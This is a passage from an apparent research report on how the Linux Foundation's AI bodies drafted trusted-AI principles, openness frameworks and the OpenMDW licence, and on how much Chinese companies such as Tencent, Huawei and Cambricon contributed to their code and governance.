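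Nine lists are a small sample for a committee that met every two to four weeks, and most of the other entries give only an agenda. Members also did much of their work on Slack, a chat service, and the committee complained in 2023 that it lost its Slack notes after three months. Cao could have commented on drafts there or by email, and the principles group still listed him as a member in late 2021. But none of the tasks recorded in the minutes of July and November 2020 went to him. They went to people such as Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI, Susan Malaika of IBM and Alka Roy, who had worked for AT&T. Cao was probably a minor contributor after April 2020.

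### Drafting the eight principles

Ouali's group started by collecting principles that companies, governments and professional bodies had already published. The work was slow at first. In early October 2019, committee members on a call weren't sure whether Orange still wanted to lead. In January 2020 they discussed a "backlash" against organisations that published principles with too few practical examples. By April the group was still working on a two-page draft.

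Cao presented Tencent's principles on 29 April 2020, using slides titled *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020) from the company's in-house Tencent Research Institute. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, had proposed in 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. According to the institute, its head, Jason Si, shortened this to ARCC, pronounced "ark", because he thought an ethical ark would protect the development of AI as Noah's had protected civilisation.

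The brief minutes of Cao's session record that the group "aligned Tencent principles with draft principles" and would review the terms "private," "secure" and "govern." The group may have changed its draft to suit Tencent, or only checked the two lists for conflicts. Orange was due to present its own principles a month later, so Tencent's presentation was not a special concession.

On 13 May the group revised its terms without Cao. In July it took in comments from AT&T, which led it to add explainability, and from Marta Ziosi of AI for People, a non-profit. It also asked all members to get approval inside their own organisations. Tencent's slides had included the same idea as explainability, under the term "comprehensible", ten weeks earlier. Its absence from the draft until July suggests that the April session had not changed the draft much.

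From August to November, the group prepared slides for the governing board's meeting on 1 December. The foundation announced the principles on 8 February 2021 under the acronym RREPEATS. *LF AI & Data Announces Principles for Trusted AI* (Roy, 2021) named eight people on the team. Three worked for Orange or its Silicon Valley office, and Cao was the only one from a Chinese company.

Roy also wrote that the technical council had approved the list, but the council's minutes don't confirm it. LF AI & Data's *LF AI Foundation Technical Advisory Council (TAC) Meeting Minutes* (2020) record 3 December votes on a software project and the previous minutes, but nothing on the principles. LF AI & Data's minutes for 17 December and 14 January are similar. Roy may still be right, since the council could vote by email. Chinese companies and projects had six of the council's sixteen votes at the time.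 Tencent controlled two of those six, but its representative isn't marked as attending any of the three meetings.

The table condenses Roy's definitions and sets each beside the closest point in Tencent's slides.

| Principle | Definition | Closest point in Tencent's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | An independent team can use the same methods, data, code and models in an equivalent setting and reach the same conclusions | None |
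| Robustness | The system stays stable, resilient and effective as its surroundings change, and someone continually assesses and manages its risks | Reliable: testing and validation |
| Equitability | The AI and the people behind it take deliberate steps to avoid harmful bias and unfairness, intended or not | Available: algorithmic fairness |
| Privacy | The system protects data throughout its life, including what it generates about users, and nobody uses the data to discriminate unlawfully or unfairly | Reliable: privacy and data protection |
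| Explainability | People with varying expertise, including the public, can get an explanation of how the system works and why it made a specific decision | Comprehensible: explanations of decisions |
| Accountability | The AI and the people behind it explain, justify and take responsibility for its decisions and actions | Controllable: human responsibility |
| Transparency | Users know when they are dealing with an AI, what it is for and what its limits are, and where feasible they can learn about its training and testing data | Comprehensible: information on purpose, function and limits |
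| Security | Developers test safety and security throughout the system's life, within a well-defined domain of use, and protect the people it affects | Reliable: protection against cyberattacks |

Seven of the eight principles have a counterpart in Tencent's slides, but this is weak evidence that Tencent influenced them. Lists of AI principles already resembled one another by 2019, so the group would probably have written something similar without hearing from Tencent. Spohrer had also pointed the group to a Harvard comparison of 32 such lists, which sorted their contents into eight themes.

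### What the group left out

The most important omission is human control. Under "controllable" in its slides, Tencent called for effective human control, limits on where people may apply AI, benefits that substantially outweigh the risks, and precautions to ensure that any future AI with general or superhuman abilities serves humanity. The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), an article promoting Ma's framework, said more bluntly that humans must "always" be in charge. It also argued that fear of extinction shouldn't stop people from pursuing new technology, so Tencent's principle was not a call to slow down.

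RREPEATS kept human responsibility as part of accountability but dropped the rest of "controllable". Its nearest equivalent to a limit on applications is a reference to a well-defined domain of use, which describes the scope of testing. The commentary in the group's slides for the board, LF AI & Data's *Linux Foundation AI Principles* (2020), mentions control twice: reproducible results support the idea that machines are "predictable and under humans' control", and accountable people can explain an AI and "in the end control it". Both remarks treat control as a benefit of another principle, and neither appears in Roy's announcement.

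The group had Chinese, European and American versions of human control available and adopted none of them, so this doesn't look like Western companies rejecting a Chinese idea. The board slides cite the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, whose first requirement is human agency and oversight. They also cite the principles that an advisory board drew up for the US Department of Defense in 2019, which include being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The RREPEATS definitions of equitability, explainability and security follow the Defense Department's text closely, in places almost word for word. The team that produced them included a Tencent employee, so the origin of the wording evidently didn't bother anyone at this level of generality.

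The minutes don't record a reason for the omission. "Govern", one of the three terms up for review in April, may have been the draft's term for control, but in the final text governance is only one of the means to accountability. Control may have been left out partly because RREPEATS was for open-source projects, which cannot switch off other people's copies of their published code.

Tencent's slides also included a right to challenge decisions made by AI and remedies for people it harmed, but both commitments disappeared. The slides' goal of having AI reach as many people as possible remains only in Roy's introduction, as a "vision to expand access".

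Control was the part of Tencent's list most relevant to highly capable AI. There is no sign of an argument about it, so its omission is not evidence that IBM and Tencent would have disagreed. But the group's agreement on the other principles doesn't show that they could have agreed on this one.

### Webinars but no certificate

Roy invited projects to adopt the principles and report back. The board slides also included a proposal to test the principles on one Linux Foundation project throughout its life cycle. The principles group held three webinars in 2021: an introduction on 10 February, one on practical examples on 28 April, and one on tools and techniques on 27 October. By October 2022 the committee considered the group's work complete. The minutes don't list any project that adopted the principles or completed the proposed test.

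It would have been hard to tell whether a project had adopted the eight principles. The definition of robustness, for example, does not specify how stable a system has to be or who decides. Tencent and IBM could both have endorsed all eight without changing any code. The minutes show that Cao gave a presentation and that others compared it with their draft, but not whether any company later tested its models differently. Determining that would require evidence from the companies, such as test results or a new release procedure.

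Tencent now publishes five principles of its own, including serving humanity, setting "safety red lines" and contributing to technical standards. They do not mention RREPEATS or LF AI & Data, and they no longer include the word "controllable".

Issuing a certificate would have required the committee to be more precise. On the September 2019 call, Singh described a path from lineage to certification to badging, and suggested building on IBM's FactSheets, a proposal for suppliers to document how their AI services conform to set requirements. By December 2020, the board slides listed badges and certificates as long-term ideas to explore. In May 2023, the committee planned to discuss "whether we want to go ahead with badges".

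The committee apparently decided against badges, or never decided. The slides it presented to the technical council that September (LF AI & Data, 2023) included plans for a podcast, an event, a standard format for describing what goes into an AI system, and a study of ways to evaluate language models, but no badge. LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI*, a page updated after the committee stopped being a separate body in 2024, still describes certification as a future direction, so the committee almost certainly never issued a certificate.

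By August 2024 the foundation had a badge for AI models, according to LF AI & Data's *Generative AI Commons* (2024). The badge rates how much of a model the developers publish and under what licences, so a dangerous model could earn the highest grade if its developers published everything.

### New chairs, a new name and a US consortium

The committee's minutes stop in November 2020 and resume on 31 October 2022. Malaika had called a meeting to decide what to do after a change in leadership, including whether the committee should keep meeting every month. She invited people from IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), SAS and several smaller organisations, none of them Chinese.

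By late April 2023 the committee had four new chairs, according to LF AI & Data. Suparna Bhattacharya of HPE, an American company, was the chair for Asia, and Cao was an ordinary participant. The change probably happened around the October 2022 meeting. Singh and Ouali were no longer chairs either, so the change is weak evidence of attitudes to Tencent in particular. However, IBM replaced Singh with Malaika, while Tencent kept no chair. Tencent had also left the foundation's top tier by mid-2024, which suggests that its interest had faded generally.

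The Trusted AI Committee recovered after a session on the EU's AI Act in April 2023 brought in new members. It began discussing its documentation format with European experts on regulation and with AI Verify, an AI-testing initiative in Singapore. The committee was still international, but its September 2023 report to the technical council names nobody from a Chinese company.

On 22 February 2024, LF AI & Data announced that the committee had become the Responsible AI Workstream of the Generative AI Commons. The Commons had asked for the change, according to LF AI & Data's *Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) Version 0.9* (2025). The workstream's remit explicitly included AI safety and legislation, and it was meant to focus on writing documents and draft standards.

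LF AI & Data also joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium that month. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, led the consortium of more than 200 members. White, Malaika and colleagues reported that people from the Generative AI Commons had joined all five of the consortium's working groups, including those on evaluating capabilities and on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These subjects are much closer to the risks of highly capable models than anything in RREPEATS.

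Huawei and ZTE were among the foundation's top-tier members. Through its membership of the consortium, the foundation was now also helping a project that, according to White and colleagues, would prepare the United States for the next generation of AI. In principle, a test that NIST developed could have reached Chinese companies through the foundation. Working closely with one government also makes it harder for the foundation to present itself as neutral. White and colleagues did not say whether anyone from a Chinese company had joined the five groups. Vini Jaiswal of TikTok, who chaired the technical council, was one of the post's seven authors.

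In August 2024, the workstream was meeting every other Thursday under Bhattacharya, Malaika and Andreas Fehlner of the ONNX project. It was writing a set of voluntary guidelines called the Responsible Generative AI Framework, and its slides list Anni Lai of Futurewei among ten possible co-authors. Tencent isn't mentioned, so Futurewei had become the main link between the Chinese members and this work.

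The guidelines came out in March 2025, and in June the workstream was still asking for volunteers in LF AI & Data's *Navigating the Generative AI Landscape Responsibly* (2025). The latest dated sign of activity is a talk on 24 September 2025 by Haluk Demirkan, a member of the workstream's steering committee. ISSIP, a professional association, advertised the talk in *Lunch and Learn* (2025). The workstream may well still meet, but its page has no meeting entries after September 2023, so it is harder to tell who attends now than it was in 2019.

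## What the published frameworks ask of developers

LF AI & Data's Generative AI Commons has published two frameworks for people who build or release AI models. The Model Openness Framework ranks a release by which parts the developer publishes and under what licences. The Responsible Generative AI Framework, from the Commons' Responsible AI Workstream, offers voluntary advice in nine areas, from fairness to energy use. The Linux Foundation has also written a licence for AI models, called OpenMDW. A company that followed all of this would publish more of its work and document it better, but it would not have to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

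### How the Model Openness Framework ranks a release

Companies often describe a model as open source when they have published little more than its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or when its licence restricts what people may do with it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) calls this "openwashing" and proposes judging completeness and openness separately. A release is complete if the developer publishes every component of the model, and a component is open if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose.

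The framework has sixteen components. Sample outputs are optional, and the rest fall into three classes. Each class also requires everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights and metadata, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools |
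| I, Open Science | Training datasets, the code that prepared them, research paper, training logs, weights saved at intermediate stages |

A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks. A data card summarises the training data, so a developer can write one without releasing the data.

The required licence depends on the component. Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the definition of open source. Datasets and weights need a permissive data licence such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0, and documents need CC-BY-4.0, CC0 or an equivalent licence.

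A developer qualifies for a class only by publishing every component it requires. One who published every dataset and every line of code but left out the data card would not qualify for any class. White and colleagues preferred this to a calculated index because developers then know exactly which components to publish.

Developers rate their own models by entering each component and its licence in a web form, the Model Openness Tool, which works out the model's class and generates a badge and a file listing the contents of the release. No central authority checks the answers, but users can file a dispute if they think a developer has misrepresented a model. Otherwise, White and colleagues rely on companies' concern for their reputations.

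### A release worked through the classes

ByteDance released its Seed-OSS-36B models under Apache-2.0, a common software licence that allows free commercial use, according to VentureBeat's *TikTok parent company ByteDance releases new open source Seed-OSS-36B model*. Suppose another Chinese company used the same licence for a model and published the components marked "yes" below. (The release is invented.)

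| Component | Published? | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Counts towards Class III |
| Final weights and metadata | Yes | Count towards Class III if Apache-2.0 is acceptable for weights |
| Technical report, evaluation results, model card | Yes | Count towards Class III if their licence suits documents |
| Data card | No | Rules out Class III, and so every class |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Counts towards Class II |
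| Training and evaluation code | No | Rules out Class II |
| Training datasets and the code that prepared them | No | Rules out Class I |

The company's weights are a borderline case. White and colleagues argued that weights are data, and that a software licence may not give users clear rights to modify and redistribute them. But they also cited GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI released under Apache-2.0, as an example of an open model. Given that precedent, the company's weights would probably pass, though a strict reader could object.

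The missing data card is a bigger problem, but the company could fix it by writing a short description of its data. It would then qualify for Class III without changing or retesting the model. Class II would be harder to accept because competitors could study the training code. Many companies would refuse Class I, since training data is the component developers most often withhold.

The rules set the same requirements for Chinese and Western developers. NVIDIA, for example, now releases Nemotron models under OpenMDW, which avoids the argument about weights, but each model's class would still depend on which components NVIDIA published.

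White and colleagues' other example, BLOOM, is more troubling for safety. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released this language model under OpenRAIL, a licence that restricts how people may use it. Because of these restrictions, White and colleagues classed BLOOM as "source available" rather than open. A developer that forbade the use of its model in weapons would also not qualify for any class, though it could reach the highest if it allowed every use.

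The framework counts licence restrictions as a defect. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since vague restrictions create legal risk for honest users and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. But licence restrictions are among the few safeguards a developer can attach to weights that anyone can download.

### The OpenMDW licence and its users

*For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Linux Foundation's application to the OSI, reports that researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework had trouble working out which licence belonged on which component. OpenMDW was meant to solve this with one short licence for the whole release. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation launched it in 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May.

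The licence lets people use the model and everything supplied with it "without restriction". They must keep the licence and any notices when they redistribute the material. If they sue someone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, they lose their rights under the licence, unless they were sued first. The licence places no conditions on what people do with the model's output. It makes users responsible for clearing any rights that other people hold in the material, which could include copyright in the training data.

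OpenMDW applies only to what a developer chooses to release, so it doesn't require anyone to publish data, test results or a model card. It also rules out safety conditions on use. Dolan affirmed that the licence meets the OSI's rule against discriminating between fields of endeavour, which a version that banned the design of pathogens would break.

Dolan wrote on 20 August that much of the OSI reviewers' discussion was about whether the OSI would approve a licence that ends when a user sues over copyright. The reviewers were still exchanging messages eight days later.

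By the end of August, 12 publishers had used OpenMDW for 48 models or groups of models, according to a census on the licence's own website (cross, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, 2026). NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them. Other users include the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside.

Two Chinese organisations are among the users. ByteDance released its whole Seed-X series under version 1.0 of the licence, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released OpenSeek-Small under it. Dolan's list of adopters included no models from Huawei, Alibaba or Tencent, so paying for membership is not closely tied to using the foundation's licence. Still, developers in both countries have adopted a Linux Foundation text. Doing so was easy, because the licence requires almost nothing of a developer who has already decided to publish.

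The Beijing academy's release also shows a weakness of self-reporting. OpenSeek-Small's download page has at times named a different licence from the one in the release itself, as cross found. A badge that relies on a developer's own account of sixteen components will sometimes be wrong too, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

### Nine dimensions of responsible AI

The Responsible Generative AI Framework is much broader. Its Japanese edition, *責任ある生成AIフレームワーク（RGAF）* (Demirkan, Zaalouk and colleagues, 2025), gives definitions, difficulties and possible remedies for each of its nine dimensions. It also compares the framework with the EU AI Act, the AI framework of the US standards agency NIST, Singapore's AI strategy and China's AI development plan. The table gives an example of the advice in each dimension and summarises the entry for China.

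| Dimension | Example of the advice | Entry for China |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred and aligned | Involve a wide range of people in design | The government stresses this but has no clear guidelines |
| Accessible and inclusive | Lower costs with subsidies and open-source tools | The government wants responsible development but has no clear guidelines |
| Robust, reliable and safe | Block output that encourages self-harm, violence or crime | Software should keep working when some components fail |
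| Transparent and explainable | Publish and document the model's whole life cycle | Providers should make generative AI services more transparent and accurate |
| Accountable and rectifiable | Keep audit trails and put someone in charge | Guidelines cover responsibility, including liability for incidents |
| Private and secure | Encrypt data and restrict access to it | Laws cover cybersecurity and personal information |
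| Compliant and controllable | Build in controls and audit compliance regularly | Companies should set up compliance systems |
| Ethical and fair | Audit for bias | Guidelines cover discrimination in uses such as facial recognition |
| Environmentally sustainable | Measure and disclose carbon emissions | Green principles cover renewable energy and electronic waste |

The list again includes human control, which RREPEATS, the foundation's 2021 principles, omitted. Demirkan and colleagues define a controllable system as one that people can direct, correct and, if necessary, shut down. They recommend built-in control mechanisms, such as adjustable settings, but a developer wouldn't learn from this how to test whether a shutdown works.

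The safety dimension has a similar gap between aim and advice. Its definition requires systems to be provably safe, rather than assumed safe on the basis of tests or argument. Hardly any large language model could meet that standard. The recommended measures are much more ordinary: content filters, fact checks, continuous monitoring and existing safety benchmarks, such as those from the industry group MLCommons. These are sensible, and many companies already use them.

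Demirkan and colleagues left the design of a scoring system for later, but suggested that developers could simply score each part of an AI system on every dimension and take an average, perhaps a weighted one. A plain average would let a good score for energy use make up for a bad one for safety. The Model Openness Framework doesn't allow this, since a model missing one component required for a class doesn't qualify for that class. A minimum score for safety would have been a better approach.

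LF AI & Data answered that "there is no plan to aim for regulations" when asked whether the framework should become regulation. This probably made it easier for companies under different governments to agree on the text, but it also lets a company endorse all nine dimensions and ignore any remedy it finds inconvenient.

### Does the framework match Chinese policy?

LF AI & Data announced that the nine dimensions "align with the elements" of the four government frameworks. This claim is weak for China, because Demirkan and colleagues themselves found no clear Chinese guidelines on two of the nine dimensions. At most, the dimensions and the Chinese framework share a general aim.

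Transparency appears to be a better match. The entry for China closely follows a clause in Article 4 of the country's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, which directs providers to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate. But an earlier clause in the same article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", and none of the nine dimensions includes anything similar, so a developer could follow the framework's advice on transparency and still break that requirement.

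The comparison doesn't establish a match on control. The framework defines control as people's ability to direct a system or shut it down, whereas the entry for China is about companies obeying the law and individuals facing liability when they don't. This may be a fault in the comparison rather than a difference in policy, because China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, lists loss of control over AI among its risks.

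The comparison has other signs of haste. In the Japanese edition, the EU and NIST entries on sustainability are identical. Both describe documenting energy use as mandatory, although NIST's framework is voluntary.

By April 2026 LF AI & Data was describing the alignment differently. In a list of software tools for the nine dimensions, it named the NIST framework, the EU AI Act, an international management standard (ISO/IEC 42001) and principles from the OECD and UNESCO, but no longer named China or Singapore. The foundation gave no reason for the change and may only have preferred better-known documents. Whatever the reason, the earlier claim to match Chinese policy is not strong evidence that anyone negotiated a common position with China.

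### Who wrote the documents

The Responsible Generative AI Framework lists four authors and twenty other contributors, but not their employers. Of the authors, Suparna Bhattacharya worked for Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Susan Malaika for IBM. At least two of the other contributors had ties to Chinese companies: Anni Lai of Futurewei, who co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, and Vini Jaiswal, who worked for TikTok when drafting began in February 2024.

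That makes at least two of the twenty-four contributors, neither of them a lead author. There could be more, since other contributors' employers are harder to establish. Four Chinese companies had votes on LF AI & Data's technical council in mid-2024, and the council agreed to publication on 30 January 2025. Chinese companies therefore had a chance to object, but this doesn't show that they shaped the text.

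The Model Openness Framework followed a similar pattern. Its six authors listed affiliations with the Linux Foundation, the Generative AI Commons, Oxford and Columbia, and they thanked Lai and eight others for reviewing it. In both cases, the evidence is consistent with a Chinese-linked company commenting on drafts written mostly by others. Lai's comments may have been important, but the published documents don't identify them.

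### Little evidence of use so far

The Responsible Generative AI Framework was still at version 0.9 in April 2026, more than a year after its release. By then, LF AI & Data had matched 32 free tools to the framework's nine dimensions. Some of these tools go beyond the framework's own advice. For example, researchers can use Inspect AI, a general system for evaluating models, to test for dangerous capabilities. But the list has no guidance on which tests developers should run or which results should worry them.

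The most detailed claim of practical use is about TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit that developers could install. LF AI & Data's *Part 2* (2026) explained how TrustyAI can block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, watch for bias while a system is running, record reasons for decisions and remove personal information. The post matches this existing toolkit to the framework but doesn't name a company that changed its practice because of the framework.

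In June 2026, the G7's digital ministers published a framework calling for shared language on AI openness, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. China is not in the G7, so if developers adopt the ministers' terms instead of the foundation's, Chinese companies will have had less say in them.

### No tests for dangerous capabilities

White and colleagues excluded subjects including AI safety, red-teaming, bias, security and privacy from their framework because they thought other methods or bodies could deal with these better. This was a fair limit for a project about licences, and one would expect the Responsible Generative AI Framework to cover these subjects instead.

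None of the remedies under its nine dimensions involves testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, setting a level of risk at which a company should withhold a release, or reporting incidents to anyone outside the company. The nearest equivalents are general risk assessments, internal logs and a way for users to send feedback. Demirkan and colleagues also recommended DecodingTrust, a benchmark for language models, but its tests cover areas such as toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and resistance to manipulated input.

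Companies from both countries have accepted more demanding terms elsewhere. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu is one of the companies missing from the foundations' records, so its signature suggests that Chinese developers can join frontier-safety agreements without going through a foundation.

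China's AI Safety Governance Framework also goes further on some of these points. It discusses the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and calls for developers and service providers to share information about risks and incidents. Both sides had therefore already expressed concern about these subjects publicly when the workstream was drafting or reviewing its advice. The foundation could have drawn on this material if its members had wanted a shared test or reporting form.

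### Can openness help outside auditors?

White and colleagues accepted that their classes ignore how a model behaves, and that bias and other harms "remain a concern". They replied that publishing models and data allows outsiders to audit them. This is a good reply for many problems. Researchers who have the training data can search it for private information or check whether it under-represents some groups. With the evaluation code and data, they can rerun a company's benchmarks to check its published scores.

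The value of a release to auditors depends on its class. White and colleagues acknowledged that Class III doesn't provide enough to confirm everything a developer claims. Class II lets outsiders repeat the benchmarks, but they need Class I to examine the training data. But many tests of dangerous capabilities require only the weights, and anyone who can download them can run these tests without asking the developer. An American laboratory can test a Qwen model even if the American and Chinese governments aren't talking to each other. This may be the most useful contribution of open releases to safety between the two countries.

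A badge doesn't provide money for an audit or require the developer to act on its findings. Demirkan and colleagues matched every item in the Model Openness Framework to one of their nine dimensions, but matched none of them to the dimension that includes safety. They described openness as an important part of responsible AI, but said it doesn't automatically make a model trustworthy.

Timing is the bigger problem. A developer who finds bias in a published model can correct it in the next version, and the delay may be tolerable. But once the weights are public, the developer can't take them back or monitor how people use them, as White and colleagues noted. An audit that found at that stage that the model could give expert help with pathogens would come too late. Auditors looking for such dangers need access before release, which a company can grant privately.

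## What the code and studies of contributors show

Chinese companies have written a lot of code for projects in LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation, but hardly any of it was for safety. A foundation can still spread a safer practice through its software, even if nobody reads its frameworks. Two safer ways of loading models reached developers in both countries without Chinese and Western companies negotiating.

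### What Chinese organisations donated

Baidu and Tencent made the donations that the Linux Foundation had announced in March 2018, and ZTE and Zilliz donated projects over the next two years. The newest donation, AIRSEAI, came from a Shenzhen research institute in August 2026.

| Project | Donor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | Baidu | Moves machines between training jobs as demand changes, and keeps a job running if it loses some of them |
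| Angel | Tencent, with Peking University | Splits the training of large models across many machines |
| Adlik | ZTE | Compresses trained models and converts them to run faster on particular hardware |
| Milvus | Zilliz | Stores texts and images as lists of numbers and finds those most similar to a query |
| AIRSEAI | Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society | Gives robot developers a common framework |

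EDL, Angel and Adlik make AI faster or cheaper to run. EDL's fault tolerance makes training more reliable, but it doesn't affect whether the finished model is safe. A company could use Milvus to spot near-copies of known harmful images, though most people use it for search or to find documents that help a chatbot answer a question.

AIRSEAI is the most relevant to safety, because robots can injure people. If many robot makers used one framework, a force limit or standard emergency stop added to it could reach all of them at once. However, the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (2026) presents the project mainly as a remedy for fragmentation in robotics. AIRSEAI is also too new for anyone to judge how many companies will use it.

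### IBM's safety tools

LF AI & Data's best-known safety tools came from IBM, which donated three toolkits in 2020. One of them, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, lets developers test attacks on their own models and includes defences against them. Some attacks alter an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Others add bad examples to the training data, copy a model by querying it repeatedly, or infer whose records it was trained on.

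AI Fairness 360 measures whether a model treats groups differently and includes algorithms for reducing those differences. One of its measures, disparate impact, divides the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group by the rate for an advantaged group. If a bank's model approves 30% of women's applications and 50% of men's, the ratio is 0.6. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. AI Explainability 360 collects methods for explaining a model's decisions, such as finding a small change to an application that would have reversed the result.

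IBM's researchers wrote most of the code. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, partly funded the robustness toolbox, and Two Six Technologies, a US defence contractor, contributed to it. Chinese companies seem to have contributed little or nothing to any of the three tools. The simpler explanation is that they had no product that depended on these tools, though the military funding may have put some of them off. The Trusted AI Committee's 2019 plan to try IBM's bias toolkit on Tencent's Angel would have given Tencent a reason to get involved, but the plan faded within weeks.

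The robustness toolbox was still getting new releases in 2025, but the other two had slowed down. The latest packaged release of AI Fairness 360 was from 2024, and that of AI Explainability 360 was from 2023. IBM designed all three mainly for models that classify or predict, so they are less useful for building chatbots.

### Making PyTorch run on Chinese chips

Huawei and Cambricon have concentrated on making PyTorch work with their own chips. When a program uses PyTorch to multiply two tables of numbers, a component called the dispatcher selects the version of that operation written for the chip in use. PyTorch itself includes the code for NVIDIA's chips, but other chip makers can keep their code in a separate plug-in and connect it through a reserved slot called PrivateUse1. PyTorch (2023) published instructions for using this slot.

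PyTorch automatically loads Huawei's plug-in, torch_npu, once a developer has installed it, according to a PyTorch post on connecting outside chips. The developer then writes "npu" where an NVIDIA user would write "cuda", and much of the program can stay the same.

Huawei is cut off from NVIDIA, so it needs an alternative for its own use, and it can't easily sell Ascend chips to customers whose existing programs don't run on them. It could maintain torch_npu alone, but PyTorch changes quickly. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reported three releases in the third quarter of 2026. Any release could break a plug-in that PyTorch's own developers never test. Huawei therefore wants the interface and its tests "upstream", in the shared PyTorch code, where other developers would notice any breakage before a release.

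OpenReg, a simulated chip inside PyTorch, is an example of upstream work. It connects through PrivateUse1 as a real chip would, so a change that breaks the interface should fail a test even if nobody involved owns an Ascend chip. Other chip makers can also copy it when they write their own plug-ins, according to PyTorch's *OpenReg*.

Much of this happens in the Accelerator Integration Working Group, which Huawei helped to start. The group's notes (2025) list eight people at a meeting on 20 November, including three from Huawei and others from Intel and AWS. Jiahao Chen of Huawei presented progress on OpenReg. The meeting began at 10 a.m. in Beijing, or 6 p.m. the previous day in California, so it fell within normal working hours only for the Chinese participants. One meeting is limited evidence, but none of the attendance lists from the Trusted AI Committee included more than one person from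 a Chinese company.

Cambricon describes its approach as "Upstream First". According to PyTorch, the company's contributions include work on PyTorch's compiler, training across several machines, and the profiler, which measures where a program spends its time.

The Chinese companies still depend on infrastructure that others provide. The PyTorch Foundation named Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the members whose help with automated testing had been critical. Huawei's Fred Li told the Linux Foundation in September 2026 that his company was still working towards "native development, native release, native distribution" for Ascend, which suggests that Ascend doesn't yet have the same standing as NVIDIA's chips.

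This work affects how widely a safe default can spread, though it isn't safety work itself. Someone who uses an Ascend chip through torch_npu is running ordinary PyTorch and would normally get its default settings, unless Huawei's plug-in overrides them. MindSpore users wouldn't get PyTorch's defaults, because MindSpore is Huawei's own framework. The better PyTorch runs on Chinese chips, the less reason Chinese developers have to move to a framework with separate defaults.

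### How much code comes from China

More than 250 organisations across China contribute to PyTorch Foundation projects, according to the Linux Foundation, which did not explain how it reached this figure. The count covers at least six projects, including vLLM and Ray, and might include universities as well as companies. It might also give an organisation that made one minor correction the same weight as Huawei. The figure is good evidence that many Chinese developers use this software closely enough to contribute to it, but it does not measure how much they contributed.

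Studies of individual commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a project's code, are more informative. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) examined three projects up to 12 September 2022: PyTorch, which Meta still owned, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers library. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses, profiles and web searches. They counted two companies as collaborating if their employees changed the same file during the same release cycle.

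The company that owned each project made most of the commits traced to companies: Meta made 84% in PyTorch, Google 85% in TensorFlow and Hugging Face 91% in Transformers. Huawei ranked seventh in TensorFlow, with about 1%. No Chinese company was in the top ten for PyTorch or Transformers.

Osborne and colleagues also interviewed ten contributors, after sending 350 invitations. One, who had worked on making PyTorch run well on an employer's graphics chips, described regular closed-door meetings with the maintainers to exchange plans for upcoming releases. Another described similar private work between Hugging Face and the developers of new models. With only ten interviews, it is hard to know how common this was, but commits and public minutes miss some of the most important coordination between companies. A Chinese company could therefore be prominent in the public groups while having little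 access to the private ones.

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied what happened after Meta gave PyTorch to a foundation. They collected the contributions that 4,138 people made to PyTorch's 73 code repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. They compared how participation changed among company employees and among people with no identified company. The comparison should remove trends that affected everybody, although the handover may have affected the second group too.

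The coefficients in the paper imply that the chance of a chip maker's contributor making a commit in a given month roughly doubled, from 9.9% before the transition began in April 2022 to 20.2% after the handover. (Yue and Nagle put the increase at 47%, apparently because they divided by the later level instead of the earlier one.) Among other outside companies, the chance fell from about 12.0% to 10.7%, a change small enough to be random. Meta's participation also fell after the announcement, so PyTorch gained few contributors overall.

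ChatGPT came out two months after the handover and could have caused a rush of interest from chip makers. Yue and Nagle tested this by looking at TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control, and found no comparable increase among chip makers there. More likely, chip makers had been afraid of depending on Meta. They have to spend heavily to make their hardware work with PyTorch, and Meta could have wasted that investment by dropping support. App developers had less to lose because they use PyTorch's ordinary commands.

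Chinese companies hardly appear in these data. Ten people from Alibaba made 21 commits to PyTorch during the period, seven from Tencent made 31, and six from ByteDance made eight. Meta's employees made 52,851. The same three companies were somewhat more active in Google's TensorFlow, with 291 commits.

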